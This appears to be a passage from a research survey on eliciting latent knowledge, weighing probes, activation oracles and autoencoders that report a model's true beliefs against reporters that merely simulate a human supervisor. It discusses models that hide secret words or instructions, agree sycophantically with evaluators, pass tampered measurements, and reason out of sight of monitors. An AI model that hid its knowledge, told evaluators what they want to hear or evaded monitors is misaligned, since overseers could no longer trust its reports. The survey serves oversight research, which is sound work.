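The models had trouble learning some of Bob's mistakes from the labels, such as his belief that the largest city in a region is its capital. The floor for that set was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93, which left almost no gap to close.

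### What competed with the truth?

The probes learned from the labels of Alice, the supervisor, who is right about the hard questions too, so her beliefs never differ from the truth. Bob's beliefs do differ from it, but a reporter that always answered as Bob would doesn't fit the probe's training labels, because it would place New York in the Southern Hemisphere and a correct label for New York rules that out. The main alternative that does fit the labels is a probe that predicts the model's own output.

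The experiment is therefore good evidence that probes can find the truth in a model that has learned to say something else, but weaker evidence that they would find the truth rather than the labeller's own belief. Fine-tuning had also taught the models to give Alice correct answers to hard questions, using labels that real supervisors couldn't supply, and this may have made the truth easier to find.

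Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's performance above chance, on questions like those in training, was at least 95% of the best layer's. Developers could apply this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions.

The results also depended on the method and the question format. CCS, the consistency method from the previous section, rarely followed the model's output, but it closed only 54% of the gap. When its training data included Bob's questions, as its designers had intended for untrusted cases, it closed only 15%. For Mistral 7B, CCS closed 67% of the gap when every question had the same format and essentially none when the formats varied.

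Mallen and colleagues also tried the more modest goal of flagging suspect answers without correcting them. They recorded the outputs of the probes in every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was for each new question. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The method depends on the model processing the two cases differently.

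*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, a recurrent network, which carries a compressed memory forward as it reads. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.75 in a transformer of similar size. The paper doesn't report how much of the gap the probes closed, but the models' own answers for Bob can serve as the floor and those for Alice as the ceiling. Mamba's answers averaged 0.59 for Bob and 0.84 for Alice, so the probe closed about 75% of the gap. The same calculation gives about 68% for the transformer.

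The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one architecture. But on some arithmetic sets, Mamba's probes did much worse than its answers to Alice. On hard subtraction questions, its answers to Alice had an AUROC of 0.91, while the best probe for Bob reached 0.75.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

In the quirky experiments, the labels for the probes were correct. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-strong generalization*, studied what happens when some labels are wrong. They fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on the predictions of a weaker one, which stood in for humans supervising a more capable AI. A GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial share of the performance gap between them.

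Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, and the student would get 90% right if it trained on correct labels. If the student scores 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

The student had to depart from its labels to do this, which is encouraging for honest reporters. The 2026 theorem on learnable mistakes implies that an exactly optimal agent would have simulated its evaluator. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, and here the students often ended up closer to the truth. But they still copied some of their supervisors' errors, and later researchers have tried to identify which.

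Many explanations of weak-to-strong generalization rely on the student having an advantage over its supervisor, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). The student may be able to represent more, train under a stronger or different penalty on complicated fits, or stop training before it has learned all the supervisor's errors.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the first explanation exact for linear learners. Write f for the correct answers and e for the supervisor's errors, so that the labels are f + e. In the simplest case, the student keeps whatever part of the labels its features can express and discards the rest. Split the errors into a part e₁ that the features can express and a part e₂ that they can't. If they can express all of f, the mean squared errors are

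supervisor: ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student: ‖e₁‖².

So the student copies e₁ in full and filters out e₂. If the features can't express all of f, the student's error also includes a fixed amount A for the missing part, and the student outperforms its supervisor only if ‖e₂‖² is greater than A.

In the diamond example, suppose a supervisor's mean squared error is 0.10, with 0.07 from careless slips and 0.03 from believing doctored footage. If the student's features can express what a person would believe but not the slips, its error falls to 0.03. That is 70% lower than the supervisor's error, but the student is still as wrong about the doctored footage as the supervisor is. A student can therefore be much more accurate than its supervisor on average and still be a perfect human simulator on the questions that matter most.

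The result covers probes and other linear methods on fixed features, but not full fine-tuning, which can change the features.

This formula also suggests why experiments with weak models may be too optimistic. Training on human text gives a model much more reason to represent what people believe than how GPT-2 labels questions, so human errors may be easier to copy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) also warns that a strong model could learn to imitate a weak model's errors if they are easy to learn. It adds that the strong model could pick up the weak model's misalignment, but does not test this.

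### Making the truth easier to learn

One remedy in the 2023 experiments was to train the student on unlabeled text related to the task before showing it the supervisor's answers. This reliably improved the student's accuracy, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes this as evidence that a model can correct its labels when the intended answer is simpler for it than the supervisor's misreading. Another was to add a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions.

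That term helps only if the student's own predictions are good. If the student initially predicts what people believe, the term would make it more confident in those predictions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore stresses the need to check whether a strong model knows the answer before trying to improve on the supervision it receives.

More data won't necessarily help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a setting in which both the model's original training data and the weak labels are biased. Brief fine-tuning on the weak labels then doesn't converge on the true function as the data grows, because mixing two biased sources generally gives another biased result.

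Li and Cai show that developers can't always tell from unlabelled data whether training will make a student worse than its supervisor. They construct two worlds and two supervisors whose answers to every question are the same in both worlds, so a student learns the same thing from them in either. Training on the first supervisor makes the student worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. Without some correct labels, any method of predicting which will happen is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

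### Tampered measurements and unfamiliar answers

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) presents four text datasets that are the closest counterpart to the SmartVault's cameras. A model learns to predict several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In some examples, every measurement indicates success although the outcome never happened. A detector trained only on cases where the measurements can be trusted must identify these examples.

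That matches ELK well, since the detector gets correct labels on easy cases and none on tampered ones. Roger and colleagues' techniques outperformed simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance. Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these models on the correct outcomes, whereas the models in the quirky experiments had been trained on the answers. This makes a failure harder to interpret, because the detector may have followed the measurements or the model may never have inferred what happened.

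*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It used 69 constructed differences between training and test data as stand-ins for moving from answers people can judge to answers they can't. By default, the reward models favoured personas that resemble internet text, rather than learning to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. Methods that use a reward model's internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed to distinguish the intended standard from others that had coincided with it in training.

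Here the reward models didn't follow the intended standard, but they didn't clearly follow a supervisor's beliefs either, so many of them belong under "neither" in the earlier counts.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Evaluation-conditioned training adds a description of the supervisor to each training prompt, which is meant to keep the model from absorbing that supervisor's errors. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better supervisor than any in the training data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests this method in two small experiments.

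The first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political articles, all written from one of four slanted viewpoints, with a label naming the viewpoint. The test prompts carried a new label, "UNBIASED". An AI grader compared the model's responses to requests from opposite sides of the same issue:

| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without viewpoint labels | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
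| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | 82.0% |

The model that never saw the slanted articles was the most even-handed, although it refused more often. Correct labels prevented a little under half of the loss that the slanted training caused. Shuffled labels gave no benefit, so the improvement came from what the labels described, not the extra text.

The second experiment comes closer to testing whether a model follows the truth or a supervisor's approval. Qwen2.5 7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. A number s, between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. If the user's answer was wrong, rejecting it earned a reward of 1 and accepting it earned s. If the user's answer was right, accepting it earned at least 1 and rejecting it earned nothing.

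If all values of s from 0.5 to 1.5 are equally common, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it. A model that can't see s therefore gets the same average reward for honest answers as for always agreeing. The untrained model already tended to agree, with a false-positive rate of 47.4%, and after training without labels the rate was 47.9%. When the reward favoured neither policy, the model stayed close to its starting point, much as in the earlier two-weight example.

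With labels that stated s, the average false-positive rate fell to 21.6% and average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8% when the test label set s to 0. Six of the nine runs learned to use the label well, while the other three still tended to agree, as the original model did. The runs differed only in their random seeds.

The experiment was easier than ELK in one important respect, because about half the training prompts rewarded the truth where more suggestible evaluators preferred a falsehood. In those prompts s was below 1, so rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it. People who can't detect a theft can't provide equivalent prompts, so a model would have to infer from their labels on other questions what a better-informed evaluator would say.

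### Reporters that read activations and answer in words

Developers now train reporters much like the one Christiano and colleagues imagined. One example is the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions such as whether a statement is true, and predictions of the text just before or after the activations.

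The trainers knew the answers to these questions because the answers came from existing text or datasets. They then tested the oracle on information that appeared nowhere in the text. In one test, they used models that gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When a model had to follow a hidden instruction without revealing it, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

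An oracle can also do well without reading anything that counts as knowledge. It can reconstruct the text the target model was processing and use it to answer, a shortcut researchers call text inversion. The human simulator does nearly the same thing with the footage.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for text inversion with models fine-tuned on biographies of 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to give facts such as the person's favourite food. It was about 14% accurate on open models, where an untrained oracle scored 5%, and 35% accurate on Claude Haiku 3.5. Text inversion can't explain the extra correct answers. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the target models themselves did barely better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

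In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training questions to discourage text inversion. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first half only. This was the most useful of several changes, which together raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

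These questions make it less useful for the oracle to reconstruct the text, but their answers come from what the target model goes on to write. An oracle could therefore learn to predict the model's statements, which was also the alternative to the truth in the quirky experiments. This matters only when the model's written reasoning is dishonest, because the labels then reward the oracle for repeating that reasoning.

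Even the improved oracles often invent details, but asking the same question several times can reduce this. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers given in at least eight of ten attempts, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This filter removes many wrong guesses because guesses vary between attempts. A human simulator would give the same wrong answer each time, so its errors would pass the filter.

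### Explanations without labels

A newer method needs no labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. After training, reconstructions from the descriptions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

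Reconstruction training resembles the ELK contest proposals that rewarded reporters for helping a second AI, and the Alignment Research Center's objection to those proposals also applies to it. Reconstruction rewards text that carries information, whether or not the text is true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries of text, then penalising large departures from that starting point. An oracle that relied on text inversion would produce summaries of the text, so the starting point isn't neutral between the two kinds of reporter.

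The descriptions contain some information about how the model reaches its output. One description of an activation from the middle of a couplet mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit details to mouse details, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the poem with a mouse rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions also contain false claims, which often fit the theme but get the details wrong, such as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty.

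Nobody can look up what the model believes to check whether a description of its activation is accurate, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* judges a description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. Indirect checks are possible. For example, suspicion of being tested appeared in the descriptions more often during tests than during real use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic.

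Demand for such tools is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards safety work of this kind, including monitors that inspect activations. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems.

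### How often did the truth win?

The answer depends on what the truth was up against:

| Experiment | Rival to the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | The model's own output | The best probes closed 75% of the gap on hard questions |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model's errors | Students avoided some errors and copied others |
| Measurement tampering | Misleading measurements | Better than simple baselines on most datasets, but not the best achievable |
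| Addition, evaluator not described | Agreement with the user | Agreement won |
| Addition, evaluator described | Agreement with the user | Truth mostly won in six of nine runs |
| Secret words | The model's refusal to say the word | The original oracle found 21% of the words |

The results favored the truth most strongly in the quirky models, where the labels had already excluded the mistaken person's view. Results were mixed in the two kinds of experiment where a supervisor's errors or preferences affected the training signal, and in the earlier test where almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies.

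These results are more informative about which conditions favor truth than about how likely training is to produce an honest reporter. Averaging them wouldn't give that probability, because the experimenters chose the questions and the alternatives to truth. The results favored truth more when the model already represented it prominently, when the supervisor's errors were hard to learn, and when the prompt identified the source of an error. They favored it less in late layers, with varied question formats, and when the model started out inclined to agree. None of the experiments changed the number of possible simulators while holding these conditions fixed, so none tested whether that number matters.

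## What evidence would settle which reporter training selects?

Developers may want to know which reporter training usually produces, or whether it could ever produce a human simulator. They can answer the first question for a given set-up by running repeated experiments. If one of those experiments produces a simulator, that answers the second question too, but getting only honest reporters doesn't rule simulators out, however many experiments they run.

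Suppose developers train 300 reporters and all of them are honest. The true rate of simulators could still be 1%, since at that rate 300 honest reporters in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Lowering this upper limit on the rate to one in a million would take about three million runs, all honest, and the limit would apply only to the model, data and procedure the developers used. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues is about certainty, so 300 honest runs don't contradict it.

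Averages over questions can also hide failures. Suppose the SmartVault's search procedure uses a reporter to screen its plans, and the reporter wrongly approves one tampering plan in 1,000. If the search tries 10,000 such plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99.99%. The worst-case method requires an argument that covers every plan, which a good average doesn't provide.

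### Train many copies and count

The most direct test is to train the same reporter many times on the same easy labels, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Testers then ask each copy hard questions whose answers they know, and sort the copies into honest reporters, human simulators and neither. If 70 out of 100 are simulators, the true share is probably between 60% and 80%, and the counting argument's conclusion is correct for this set-up. A majority of honest reporters, or of copies that are neither, would refute it.

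Results from only a few copies of a model could easily mislead. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small language model, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random weights, and trained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most copies scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they hadn't learned the answer format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero while another scored 25%, the level of guessing, or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored about 25% or more. Someone who trained a single copy at 10% could have concluded either that such models learn the format or that they don't.

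Competing rules can divide the copies even more sharply. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models that could learn either a rule based on grammatical structure or one based on word order, with 50 seeds for each mix of training sentences. Every run that stabilized scored either 100% or 0% on the test of which rule it had learned, and the mix determined how often runs learned each rule. If reporters behave like this, an average of 50% honest answers could mean that half the copies are always honest, so testers need to report each copy's results separately.

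They also need a baseline. In the video game mentioned earlier, an agent trained to collect a coin learned to go right instead. When the coin was moved, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, according to *CoinRun* (2023), but that was only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50%), and the trained agent kept moving to the right past the coin. Similarly, a reporter that answers "no" whenever the footage looks unusual would catch some thefts without using the predictor's knowledge. The hard questions should therefore include cases where the diamond is safe but the footage suggests that it's gone.

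Counting copies could also show whether the number of simulators matters, which no experiment has tested yet. Testers could pretrain models on text about one, four or sixteen observers. Each observer would be right about the easy questions and wrong about different hard ones. If training were equally likely to produce the honest reporter or any one of the simulators, and no other reporter fit the training data, the share of honest copies would fall from 1/2 to 1/5 to 1/17.

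Adding observers also adds text about observers, which could itself cause a fall like that. A second version of the experiment would divide a fixed total amount of text among the observers. If simulation becomes more common only in the first version, the amount of text explains it. If it becomes more common in both, the number of observers probably matters in itself. Testers would have to check that the models can still predict each observer when the text is divided sixteen ways.

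### Build both reporters and compare their volumes

A rare kind of reporter may never turn up among a few hundred copies, but testers can train one deliberately. Starting from the same pretrained model, they would train one copy on correct answers to both easy and hard questions, and another on correct answers to easy questions and a person's mistaken answers to hard ones. Both copies would fit the easy labels. The testers would then estimate the local volume around each copy, which is the probability that random weights near the pretrained ones behave like that copy. The behavior they compare has to include answers to hard questions, because a region defined by easy answers alone could contain both reporters.

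The comparison would favour whichever reporter has the larger region. We could also use the ratio of the sizes to weight each simulator, which a count alone doesn't do. If the honest region is 1,000 times as large as a typical simulator's, ten simulators of that size make little difference, but a million would outweigh it.

Training may not follow these volumes, just as it never reached some of the good networks that Fan and colleagues found. Testers should therefore try the method first where they can count how often training selects each outcome, such as on the two grammatical rules. As they change the mix of sentences, the rule with the larger volume should switch at about the same mix as the rule that training usually selects. If it doesn't, volume is probably a poor guide for reporters too.

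### Find how many labels change the outcome

Testers could also add a few correct labels on questions where truth and belief differ, and see how many it takes to turn simulators into honest reporters. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did the equivalent with the coin game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end.

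Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, about 2,000, made the agents much better at going for the coin wherever it was, and higher percentages helped more. To allow for agents that ran into the coin by accident, they also measured how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see.

The amount needed varies a lot between tasks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tried percentages below 2% in three maze games (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*,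 2025). With ordinary training, informative levels had to make up about 10% of the total in two of the games and 1% in the third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that if the proportion of informative levels is no greater than the shortfall in reward that training allows, an agent with the wrong goal can still count as well trained. If a reporter is trained on 100,000 labels, 50 of them for questions that people get wrong, a simulator's error rate is 0.05%. A training run that stops at an error rate of 0.1% could therefore leave the simulator in place.

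If training favours simple reporters, the number of added labels needed to make it select the honest reporter would measure the simulators' advantage. A simulator can fit these labels by storing each one as an exception. Picking out one question among 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so 60 exceptions take about 1,000 bits. If each extra bit halves a reporter's weight and training switches to the honest reporter at 60 labels, the simulators' advantage was about 1,000 bits. Having a million equally simple simulators instead of one adds only about 20 bits to that advantage, which one or two labels would cancel.

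If training selects an honest reporter without any such labels, that would be strong evidence against the counting argument's conclusion. If a dozen labels are needed, simulators have a small advantage that developers might be able to overcome. If the labels must make up 10% of the training set, as in two of the maze games, simulators have a large advantage, and developers would probably never find enough questions of the right kind.

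The added labels might also just produce a better-informed simulator. For example, labels that expose hidden screens could teach a reporter to simulate a person who checks for screens. Testers should therefore label one kind of tampering and test the reporter on another. If labels about screens also correct answers about rigged camera software, training favours honesty more generally.

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test of which wrong rule their agent had learned. They made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall. Asking a reporter hard questions on which a careless and a careful observer disagree would show which of the two it simulates.

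Choosing the training cases well can reduce the number needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also let an adversary choose the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. In the game with cheese in a corner, all of these methods worked when 1% of the underlying levels were informative. But these methods require a reliable reward on those levels, which for a reporter means correct answers to questions that people get wrong.

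### When labels alone are enough

Labels can determine all of a linear reporter's other answers if the cases that people understand are varied enough. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* makes this condition precise. The remaining ambiguity is how much the other answers can change when the weights change in ways that leave the labelled answers the same. It disappears if the features of every new case are a weighted sum of the features of cases that people have understood.

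To extend the earlier two-feature example, suppose a vault holds several diamonds. Thieves take x1 of them in full view and x2 behind a screen, and the predictor represents both numbers. Asked how many diamonds are missing, a reporter answers

w1x1 + w2x2.

The honest reporter has w1 = w2 = 1. A simulator of someone who misses hidden thefts has w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. Writing each case as (x1, x2), different labels have these consequences:

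| Labels | Weights that fit | Reporters that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (2, 0) | w1 = 1, any w2 | Both, and infinitely many others |
| 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1) | w1 = 1, w2 = 1 | Only the honest reporter |
| 1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1) | w1 = 1, w2 = 0 | Only the simulator |

In the second row, the screen might have fallen over, and the person could then count both missing diamonds. This one label excludes infinitely many dishonest reporters. It also determines the answers in cases nobody has labelled. For example, (0, 1) is (1, 1) minus (1, 0), so its answer must be 2 − 1 = 1.

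In the third row, the person overlooks the hidden theft, and ordinary training reproduces the mistake. Developers who know what the person believed can avoid this by attaching the label 1 to the case the person had in mind, (1, 0), which leaves w2 undetermined again. Adding a case where the person notices hidden thefts, such as (0, 2) with the label 2, makes w2 equal to 1. People therefore don't have to understand every case, but they have to notice each relevant feature some of the time. Prior knowledge can also replace a label. If developers know that hidden and visible thefts count equally, so that w1 = w2, the label for (1, 0) is enough.

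The cases also have to differ by enough to measure. If the thieves take gold dust and the labelled cases are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) grams, the correct labels are 1 and 1.01, and a person who rounds the second label to 1 trains a simulator.

If the condition holds and an honest linear reporter exists, every linear reporter that fits the labels exactly is also honest on the other cases, however many simulators there were at the start. Repeated training can't establish this. Developers could check whether the condition holds for a probe by testing whether the activations for hard questions are weighted sums of those for labelled ones. The guarantee doesn't cover reporters that can compute more complicated functions, and a kind of tampering that nobody has ever detected would probably violate the condition.

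### Widen the gap between model and supervisor

Honesty matters most for models that know far more than their supervisors, so testers should repeat these experiments with wider gaps in knowledge. They could keep one supervisor, train increasingly large students on its labels, and record how often each student repeats the supervisor's mistakes. If that rate falls as students get larger, the result would favour the honest reporter, and if it rises, the result would favour the simulator.

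*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) already found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded agreement. But when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete, apparently because the student had begun to learn the errors. On language tasks, stopping at the best point would have increased the share of the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers.

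A large student might repeat fewer of its supervisor's errors because training favours the truth, or because it finds the errors hard to predict. To tell these apart, testers could train another copy on mostly the supervisor's mistakes and see how easily it learns to predict new ones. If it learns easily and the ordinary student still doesn't repeat the mistakes, that is good evidence for honesty. If it can't learn to predict them, the drop in repeated errors is little evidence about how a future model that can predict them would behave.

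### Would the results carry over?

All these tests need correct answers that the supervisor doesn't have. Testers can choose a supervisor who isn't the best judge available, either by withholding information from a capable adult or, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests, by letting third-grade children supervise the strongest models. This is the best reply to the apparent dilemma that nobody can score the test without the answers, but developers could train directly on any answers somebody has.

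However, answers that somebody knows may appear in the model's pretraining text, which could make the truth unusually easy to elicit. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested one case that avoids it. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from images without classification labels, and that model became much more accurate than AlexNet.

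A second objection is that weak models make different mistakes from people. Human errors may be easier to imitate, for the reason given earlier, but they may also be harder, since people's mistakes can depend on moods and experiences that a model has no access to. Testers can measure this by using both human and model supervisors and comparing how often students repeat errors that are equally easy to predict. In early experiments by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate, and rewarding a student's confidence in its own answers could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

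The hardest objection to answer is that results may change once models far exceed their judges. Training many copies at each size can give some warning, because the share that become simulators may rise gradually before a typical run produces one. Zhao and colleagues found such gradual changes behind apparently sudden improvements in networks' ability to add numbers. But successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, and no number of runs on smaller networks would have revealed them.

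Language models may already be past any such threshold for simulating people, since they are trained to predict what people write. If so, current experiments give simulators a fair chance to appear. But the honest reporter's task may still get harder as models grow, because the models' concepts may become less like ours and take longer to translate. Tests on models with familiar concepts can't show how often training would find that longer translation.
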